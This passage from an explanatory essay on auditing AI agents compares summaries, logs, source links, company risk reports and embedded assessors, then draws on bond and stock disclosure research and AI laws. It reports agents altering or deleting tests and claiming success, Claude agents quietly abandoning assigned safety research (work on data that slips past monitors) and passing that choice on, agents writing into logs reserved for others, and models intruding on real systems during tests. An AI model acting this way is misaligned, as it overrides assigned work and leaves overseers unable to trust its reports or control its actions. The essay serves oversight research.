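Having a separate model write the summary removes one source of misleading reports. If a developer rewards an agent in training for work that looks finished, the agent may learn to report success whether or not it succeeded. The reward for a model that only writes summaries doesn't depend on the agent's results, unless its developer trains it to please the same customer.

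Blind spots are harder to remove, since a summariser built on the same model as the agent may leave out the same steps. Suppose an agent's own report omits an altered test in 40% of the runs that contain one, and a separate model's summary omits it in 20%. If the omissions were independent, both accounts would omit it in 8% of those runs. But if the separate model misses only edits that the agent also left out, both would omit it in 20%, and an overseer comparing the two accounts would see no discrepancy. Using models from different companies, as Zhang's team did, should make shared mistakes less common, but it won't eliminate them.

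The summariser also reads the agent's explanations. In the invoicing run, the agent might have written that the expected total of 10.35 was out of date. If the summary relied on that explanation, it would describe the edit as a correction, and the overseer would get the agent's excuse from what looked like an independent source.

How much such summaries omit depends on the job. Anthropic's staff found few serious gaps in the company's summaries of single computer-use interactions. But the general models that Feng and colleagues tested missed most duties left undone, even with the full log, so any summary they wrote would omit those duties too.

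A model can also omit evidence before summarising starts, when it chooses which logs to examine. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had relied on an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January.

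Even if the July account described all three incidents perfectly, its total was wrong, and readers could not have used it to find the missing transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It was far more thorough, but it still relied on Claude to judge what Claude models had done.

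Although the transcripts had existed all along, one of the incidents had gone undetected for about three months when Anthropic began its review on July 23. A letter to the company from the Office of US Rep. Casar points out that the review began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

### The unread notebook

An overseer can also miss something that agents have written down openly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's own models, includes such a case, and the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* retells it in detail.

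Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find training data that looks harmless to a monitor but would make a model trained on it misbehave. Developers need to know about such data to defend against it. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automatic scoring program. Staff rarely dealt with the agents directly and instead followed the scores, the datasets and summaries of the work.

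One agent noted in its reasoning that the task amounted to getting data past safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research, but decided to stop looking for new methods and only refine the existing ones. It recorded this decision in the notebook, and later agents read the entry and followed it. The scores still looked normal, and the experiment went on like this for three days, until somebody thought progress was slow and opened the notebook.

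This could happen without any of the agents lying. The scores measured the datasets that the agents submitted, and a dataset doesn't show which methods its author decided not to look for. More accurate scoring would therefore have made little difference. A monitor that read the notebook, or a staff member who spent a few minutes reading recent entries, might have caught the change on the first day.

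Anthropic could also have required each summary to state any change to the assigned task. That would probably have worked with these agents, which were open about what they were doing, but an agent hiding a refusal could leave the change out. According to the commentary, Anthropic was worried that people hadn't immediately noticed a model holding back on safety research, and that the behaviour had spread from agent to agent. Such behaviour would be much harder to find if agents stopped writing down their reasons.

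### Companies reporting on themselves

A company that reports on its own safety has an interest in looking safe, but it also has legitimate reasons to keep some details private. Outsiders can seldom tell which reason explains an omission, though METR has read both public and private versions of Anthropic's reports.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed Anthropic's claim that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They thought the claim was probably right, but mostly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

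The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues believed that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason for removing them, since describing what a monitor misses can help people evade it. But even when done for a good reason, this kind of redaction tends to make monitoring look better than it is, because a monitor's failures are more dangerous to publish than its successes.

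The reviewers worked only from the internal report, which was fuller than the first summary but also written by the company. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A summary can also mislead through its wording. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it would have been equally consistent with an estimate of 1.3. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private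 report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference affected how METR judged Anthropic's position. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

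A company can also write in good faith and be wrong about its own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap in filtering, which Anthropic disclosed in August. The gap affected a system that about 50,000 people used to give feedback on Claude. According to the commentary that describes the notebook, a single setting turned off both the filter that should have blocked dangerous requests and the log of what it would have flagged. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not cover this system, and the company has since downgraded the verdict it gave itself in that report.

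Readers of the February report couldn't have found this gap, because its writers didn't know about it. But Anthropic still had the conversations, so it was later able to use Claude Sonnet 5 to search them. Staff read 62 flagged conversations that weren't deliberate tests and found none that gave an attacker useful help.

Anthropic published these failures itself, which is some evidence that it reports candidly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was moderately reassured by this, assuming the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic's document can't confirm that assumption, however many failures it lists.

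### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to let some outsiders check the companies' own accounts. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and office space at Anthropic and can use internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their published conclusions, although it could have vetoed those of METR's earlier review. It can still require some redactions.

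Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and that independence includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. It is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

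METR's first major study under closer access, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, shows how much redaction can still remove. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

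In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose which important evidence it had to leave out, so readers know where the gaps are. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check whether another expert would have interpreted it the same way.

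In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to this kind of arrangement more generally, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Assessors therefore have to use a lot of judgement. If the evidence stays private, the public gets the assessor's summary instead of the company's. That is still an improvement, because METR has less reason than Anthropic to flatter Anthropic, but it doesn't let other researchers find METR's mistakes.

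Assessors also have far more material than they have time to read. Two and a half people working 40-hour weeks for eleven weeks have 1,100 hours, enough to read 4,400 runs at 15 minutes each if they did nothing else. That is about one run for every 109,000 transcripts in Anthropic's widened incident search. They therefore have to rely on automated searches, samples and employees who know where to look. The access is useful partly because it lets them follow up a suspicion without asking the company for another summary. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

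When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, along with written and spoken answers to its questions. It had to assume that Anthropic answered many of them in good faith, and warned that the process would not withstand a developer that tried to game it. Assessors with access to internal tools can check some of those answers themselves, provided the company doesn't control what the tools show them.

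### What source links can check

People who favour summaries could reply that readers needn't trust the author if each claim links to the log lines that support it, as Transect's labels do. Such links work well against invented claims. An agent that says it ran the tests when it didn't has no line to link to. In the session with the sixteen empty replies, a link from any of the user's supposed decisions would have led to a blank answer.

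Links are much less effective against omission. The agent that deleted a test could have linked each of its 16 converted tests to the right lines without revealing the deletion. The scores in the notebook case could have linked to their datasets, but none of those links would have led to the notebook.

Suppose a log contains 25 events that matter and the summary mentions 20 of them, each with a correct link. A reader who follows every link will find that all 20 claims are true but learn nothing about the other five events. To find those, the reader has to pick events from the log and check whether the summary mentions them. A random sample of ten of the 25 events would have about a 90% chance of including at least one that the summary omits. But logs don't mark which events matter, so finding ten to check could mean reading hundreds of routine lines.

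A program can do part of this work by listing every edited file, failed command and deleted test, and rejecting any summary that doesn't account for them all. Comparing the tests before and after the session would have exposed the deleted one. But in the notebook case, the program would have reported only that an agent had edited the notebook, which the agents were supposed to do.

A correct link can also support a misleading claim. In the invoicing run, "all 40 tests pass" could link to a real test result, while the edit that produced it was a few lines earlier. A reader who opened only the linked line would trust the report more without learning about the edit. Links that open at the relevant line but also show the surrounding steps would reduce this risk.

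The linked lines also have to come from a source that the agent can't write to. In some of the sessions Zhang studied, agents broke their instructions by writing entries in execution logs that only other, independent agents were supposed to edit. A summary could link to such an entry as proof that a check had taken place, even though the entry was only the agent's own claim.

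## What disclosure rules did in securities markets, and what AI law requires

Securities regulators have imposed several rules that force people to disclose information they would rather leave out. Some of these rules applied to a few securities before the rest, so researchers could compare the two groups. The effects depend largely on who receives the information. A regulator can search trade reports for misconduct, a customer can use them to bargain for a better price, and a competitor can use them to trade against whoever made the reported trades. Evidence about disclosure to one kind of reader therefore may not hold for another.

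### Publishing the prices of bond trades

Until 2002, someone selling a US corporate bond usually had to ask dealers for quotes and had no public record of what other sellers had received. On July 1 of that year, the brokers' regulator NASD, which became FINRA in 2007, launched the Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE). Dealers had to report every trade to NASD from that day, but NASD published the reports in stages, starting with the largest highly rated bonds and finishing in February 2005 with a group of mostly high-yield bonds, which riskier companies issue.

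NASD kept the reports it hadn't yet published, and researchers later used them to compare bonds before and after publication. Their studies measure what changed when customers and rival dealers could see the trades. They can't show what NASD gained from its access to the reports, because it received them whether or not it published them.

*Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2005) uses a separate database of insurance companies' trades because there are no TRACE reports from before July 2002. The insurers' trading costs fell by about 50% for bonds whose trades NASD began to publish and by about 20% for other bonds. The smaller fall could be a side effect of publication, since the price of one bond helps investors value similar ones. But costs may have been falling anyway, and a before-and-after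 comparison, even one adjusted for market conditions, can't fully rule that out. Large dealers also lost market share.

Edwards, Harris and Piwowar (2007), in *Corporate Bond Market Transaction Costs and Transparency*, had the complete record of dealers' trades, published or not, from January 2003 to January 2005. They found that costs were lower for bonds with published prices, and that a bond's costs dropped when publication began. The 2005 draft by Edwards and colleagues puts the difference at roughly five basis points, or 0.05%, which is $50 on a trade of $100,000. Investors traded about $2 trillion of bonds with unpublished prices in 2003, so publishing them all might have saved

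0.0005 × $2 trillion = $1 billion

a year. The draft treats this as a minimum, because many customers hadn't yet learned to use the new prices. (Two of the researchers worked at the SEC, which was pressing for publication, and the third had been its chief economist.)

NASD also commissioned an experiment, which is the best evidence that publication itself lowered costs. Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri (2006), in *Transparency and Liquidity*, matched 90 pairs of medium-rated bonds by industry, age, time to maturity and trading frequency. They then chose one bond from each pair at random, and NASD began publishing its trades in April 2003. Costs fell for both groups over the following months, but for most trade sizes they fell further for the published bonds. For trades of roughly $100,000 to $250,000, the extra fall was 22 or 38 basis points, depending on the cost measure.

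Publishing prices made no clear difference to the cost of trades above $1 million. Customers making these trades already paid a median trading cost of $0.31 per $100 of bonds, compared with $2.25 for the smallest trades, so they probably had less to gain from seeing other people's prices. Goldstein and colleagues also found no effect on costs in a separate group of 30 bonds that rarely traded. Publishing prices did not increase trading either, although the SEC's chairman had predicted it would.

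Dealers had been most worried about the bonds that NASD left until last. *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2013) compared the bonds in each stage with others whose status didn't change at the time. In the last group, price variation within a day fell by 24.7%, but trading volume relative to the size of the bond issue fell by 41.3%. The paper concluded that publication may help some investors and dealers while harming others.

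A 2019 revision by Asquith and colleagues, with better data, changes part of this result. It finds no significant fall in volume for any group. In the last group, the number of trades fell by 71.1%, roughly from one every three days to one every ten. Most of the lost trades were under $100,000, and supporters of TRACE had expected these small trades to increase the most. The cost of a round trip, in which a dealer buys bonds and resells the same quantity, also fell, by 22.9%.

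The revision estimates that publication cut trading costs by $605 million a year and dealers' revenue by about $695 million. Much of what customers saved was therefore revenue that dealers lost, which helps explain why dealers opposed the change.

Dealers also argued more generally that public prices would make them less willing to buy bonds for resale. Suppose a dealer buys $5 million of a rarely traded bond at $95 per $100 of face value and hopes to resell it at $96. If the purchase price is public, potential buyers may hold out for $95.25. The dealer may then offer the next seller less, or refuse to buy until another customer wants the bond. *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market* reports that trading became cheaper but dealers provided fewer and poorer services. But this argument is mainly about large trades, so it doesn't easily explain why small ones disappeared. Perhaps dealers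 no longer found small trades worth the effort.

More recent research is also divided. In *Rethinking Transparency*, Meli, Todorova and Diaz (2024) studied European corporate bonds and found that publication raised trading costs and made dealers more likely to look for a buyer before committing their own money. All three work for Barclays, which deals in bonds, so they have the opposite interest from the SEC's economists. *Secondary Market Transparency and Corporate Bond Issuing Costs* finds benefits beyond trading. Previously, only large dealers and very active funds could value a company's new bonds well. Published prices help all investors do so, and this affects what companies pay to borrow.

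FINRA compromised by publishing less than it collected. At first, for trades above $1 million in high-yield bonds or $5 million in safer ones, it published only that the size exceeded the threshold. It later began releasing the exact sizes with a six-month delay. For a time it also delayed reports of large trades in rarely traded high-yield bonds by two or four business days. FINRA still had the full details, so it could protect dealers from their competitors without giving up any information itself.

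### Opening the order book in New York and Toronto

TRACE covers completed trades. An exchange can also publish its order book, the list of orders waiting to trade. Two exchanges that did so got opposite results.

Before January 24, 2002, traders away from the floor of the New York Stock Exchange could see only the best prices at which they could buy or sell. From that day, a service called OpenBook showed subscribers the total number of shares waiting at every price, updated every ten seconds, but not the individual orders. *Lifting the Veil* (Boehmer, Saar and Yu, 2003) compared two weeks of trading in 400 stocks in January with two weeks in each of the next four months. It used the exchange's own record of orders to see how traders responded.

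By May, the typical waiting order was 12.6% smaller, and traders who cancelled an order did so about 50 seconds sooner than the January median of 290 seconds. Specialists, the exchange's official market makers, took part in less of the trading, perhaps because they no longer had privileged knowledge of the book. Trading in the most active stocks became more expensive in February, but by May costs had fallen for stocks in general, typically by 0.45 cents a share, or $4.50 on an order for 1,000 shares. Prices also stayed closer to the researchers' estimates of the shares' underlying value.

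The Toronto Stock Exchange opened its order book on April 12, 1990. Madhavan, Porter and Weaver found in *Should Securities Markets Be Transparent?* (2010) that trading costs rose afterwards, even allowing for changes in volume, volatility and share prices. They attribute this to the free option that a waiting order gives other traders. Suppose an investor leaves an order to buy 1,000 shares at $20, and bad news then reduces the value of each share to $19. Anyone who reacts before the investor cancels can sell at $20, and the investor loses $1,000. An open book makes it easier for other traders to choose when and how to trade against waiting orders, so investors protect themselves by offering worse prices or leaving fewer orders.

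Other economists had predicted the New York result. They reasoned that an open book gives traders more information in common, so each has less reason to fear that the other side knows something they don't. Traders can therefore offer better prices.

Neither study can show which difference between the two markets mattered. New York's traders limited the risk by splitting their orders and cancelling faster, which may have been harder in Toronto twelve years earlier. Both studies are also weaker than the bond experiment. Each exchange opened the book for all its stocks at once, leaving none for comparison, so something else at the same time could have changed costs in either city. Boehmer also worked in the New York exchange's research division.

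Traders who placed orders in New York's book after January 2002 knew that others were watching, and they changed their behaviour. An overseer who used those orders to learn how traders had behaved before would have underestimated how large their orders had been and how long they had left them in the book.

### How insiders respond when they must disclose their trades

US company directors and senior executives must publicly report trades in their own company's shares soon after making them. *Public disclosure and dissimulation of insider trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) adds such a duty to Kyle's model, in which market makers see only net order flow. Insiders respond by adding random noise to their trades, but prices still reveal their information faster than without disclosure, and the insiders earn less.

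A version with two rounds of trading shows how this happens. As in the earlier example, the price starts at $50, the share's true value v has a standard deviation σᵥ of $10, and noise traders' orders have a standard deviation σᵤ of 1,000 shares in each round. After the first round, the insider must truthfully disclose how many shares they traded.

1. Suppose the insider always bought 100 shares for each dollar by which the share was underpriced. If they disclosed a purchase of 1,000 shares, everyone would know the share was worth $60. The price would rise to $60, and the insider would have nothing left to gain in the second round.
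2. If market makers relied on that rule, the insider could exploit them. By selling a few shares first, the insider would convince them that the share was overpriced, then buy heavily at the lower price. A fixed rule therefore can't last.
3. The insider instead trades x = β(v − 50) + z, where z is a random number of shares. The solution is β = σᵤ/(√2·σᵥ), or about 71 shares per dollar, and z has a standard deviation of σᵤ/√2, or about 707 shares. Half the variance in the insider's orders is then pure noise.
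4. Market makers know this, so they treat the disclosed trade as a clue. They set the new price about 0.71 cents above $50 for each share the insider bought, or the same amount below $50 for each share sold.
5. In the second round, which is the last, the insider has no later profits to protect and trades without adding noise.

The insider will choose at random only if every choice is equally profitable. The table shows this for an insider who knows the share is worth $60.

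| Insider's first trade | Average profit in round one | Price after disclosure | Average profit in round two | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell 707 | −$8,839 | $45 | $15,910 | $7,071 |
| None | $0 | $50 | $7,071 | $7,071 |
| Buy 707 | $5,303 | $55 | $1,768 | $7,071 |
| Buy 1,414 | $7,071 | $60 | $0 | $7,071 |

With these numbers, the insider sells in the first round about 16% of the time, despite knowing that the price is too low. Someone who read only that disclosure would draw the wrong conclusion about what the insider knew. But the noise doesn't cancel out the benefit of disclosure, as the solutions to the two-round model with and without it show:

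| | No disclosure | Disclosure after round one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market makers' uncertainty before trading | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| After round one | $8.32 | $7.07 |
| After round two | $5.88 | $5.00 |
| Insider's average profit | $8,776 | $7,071 |

The insider earns 19% less, and the people who trade with the insider lose correspondingly less. The fact that people will adapt to a disclosure rule is therefore not enough reason to reject it. But the result depends on truthful disclosure. If the insider could report a purchase that never happened, the market makers would have no reason to believe any report.

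*Kyle Meets Friedman* extends the idea to an investor who keeps receiving new private information and must disclose each trade afterwards. The investor's problem resembles that of a consumer deciding how much to spend and how much to save.

In those models everyone sees the disclosure. *Back-Running* (Yang and Zhu, 2020) models a market in which only a competitor learns about past orders. This "back-runner" knows nothing about a share's value but gets a signal of what a well-informed investor has already traded. The back-runner uses it to infer what the investor knows and competes with them in the next round. The investor trades as before if the signal is poor, but starts to randomise their trades if it is accurate enough. A more accurate signal can therefore leave the back-runner worse off and the investor better off.

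Yang and Zhu's 2016 draft finds that back-running, in which only a competitor sees a well-informed investor's trade, delays price discovery, whereas Huddart and colleagues found that public disclosure speeds it up. The investor adds noise to its trades in both cases, but market makers can correct the price at once when the trade is public. With back-running, they have to wait for the competitor's orders.

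Neither model includes a regulator who receives the information privately. A report that only a regulator sees doesn't move the price, so it gives the insider no reason to add noise to protect later profits. An insider who is breaking the law would still want to avoid suspicion. Even investors who trade legally may time their trades so that others don't notice, as the activists did.

### What AI laws require

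Some of the main AI laws relevant to overseers require companies to keep a record, others require them to publish or submit a summary, and one requires an independent audit.

The European Union's AI Act deals most directly with logs. Its logging duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and some policing, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The events must be relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the system after its release, and checking how it operates in use. The article sets a minimum list of what to log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. That list includes the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

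Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these articles requires anyone to read every log, but under Article 21 a regulator can ask a provider for access to its logs.

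For the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, the Digital Omnibus amendments postpone the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the amendments move the date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

The Act leaves two large gaps for overseers of agents. An agent that only fixes invoicing software would usually fall outside the high-risk categories, so these articles wouldn't require a log of the test it altered. Even where they apply, "events" needn't include reasoning text or every failed attempt, so a provider could probably satisfy Article 12 with much less than a full record, if what it recorded served the article's purposes.

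Some incidents also take longer than six months to emerge. Anthropic found the January security-test incident in August, when a company that kept its transcripts for only six months would no longer have had the evidence. The Act's rule doesn't cover such internal tests, but a company might adopt the same minimum for them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires summaries. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk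 of death or serious injury.

SB 53 gives different readers different information, much as FINRA did. The state receives individual incident reports, which are exempt from public-records requests, while the public will get an annual report of anonymized, combined information. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years. Investigators can then check what was redacted, though the developer does not necessarily have to keep the logs behind the document.

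Under SB 53, critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with a weak monitor could comply fully with the reporting rule and have little to report. A low number of reported incidents may therefore mean that a company's models are safe or that it isn't finding the problems.

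New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but they must report incidents within 72 hours. A faster report is likely to be less complete, since staff may still be working out what happened, but it gives officials a better chance of asking for logs before anyone deletes them.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors who read only a company's policies would be checking one summary against another. To find problems that the company had missed or left out, they could choose runs from its logs and follow them to the final report.

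| Law | Main duty | What it requires | Main recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems can log events automatically | Record | Provider or deployer |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers keep logs for at least six months | Record | Provider, and regulators on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers keep logs for at least six months and monitor use | Record and some inspection | Deployer |
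| California SB 53 | Frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Summary | The public and the state |
| New York RAISE Act | Frameworks and incident reports | Summary | The public and the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Inspection | Auditor |

No law in the table combines all three for the same systems. The EU requires logs, but not from most ordinary coding agents. The state laws cover the largest developers, but they rely mainly on the developers' own accounts until the Illinois audits begin. The Consolidated Audit Trail, by contrast, gives regulators order-level records even if no firm has reported a problem.

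### What carries over from markets to AI

No source here tests disclosure rules on AI developers, so any lesson from the market studies is an inference. The easiest lesson to apply is that a regulator can have more detail than the public. AI companies often have good reasons not to publish logs, such as protecting customers' privacy or not helping attackers. Those reasons are much weaker grounds for withholding logs from a regulator or auditor who can protect them. FINRA's size limits would be harder to copy because an agent's log has no single field to hide.

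The savings from TRACE are less likely to carry over. Bond customers benefited because they could compare a dealer's offer with a recent price for the same bond. A customer choosing between two coding agents can't make a similar comparison from thousands of pages of logs about other people's software. A published rate of doctored tests might help, but only if both companies looked equally hard for them and counted the same things. For this purpose, a standard summary would be more useful to the public than a raw record.

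The TRACE studies also measured the cost and amount of trading, but not whether dealers cheated less or the regulator caught more misconduct. We therefore can't infer from cheaper bond trading that publishing AI companies' logs would reduce misconduct or help overseers catch it, which are the effects that matter most to an overseer.

The models of disclosure fit companies better than they fit agents. The insider in Huddart and colleagues' model adds noise to protect future profits. Most agents have nothing comparable to protect, but companies do. Under SB 53, for example, California can fine a developer for failing to follow its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise less or use vaguer wording. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting some of the content themselves, such as how to count incidents and what share of runs a company monitors.

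Lawmakers could learn most from how NASD introduced TRACE. It collected the full data first and published it in stages, and for 90 pairs of bonds it let researchers choose at random which bond's data to publish first. AI regulators have too few large developers for an experiment on that scale, but they could randomise within a company. An auditor might take a random set of runs, read the full logs for half and only summaries for the rest, then have a separate team investigate every run in the set. Repeated at several companies, this would show how many bad runs each method missed, which the bond studies did not need to measure.
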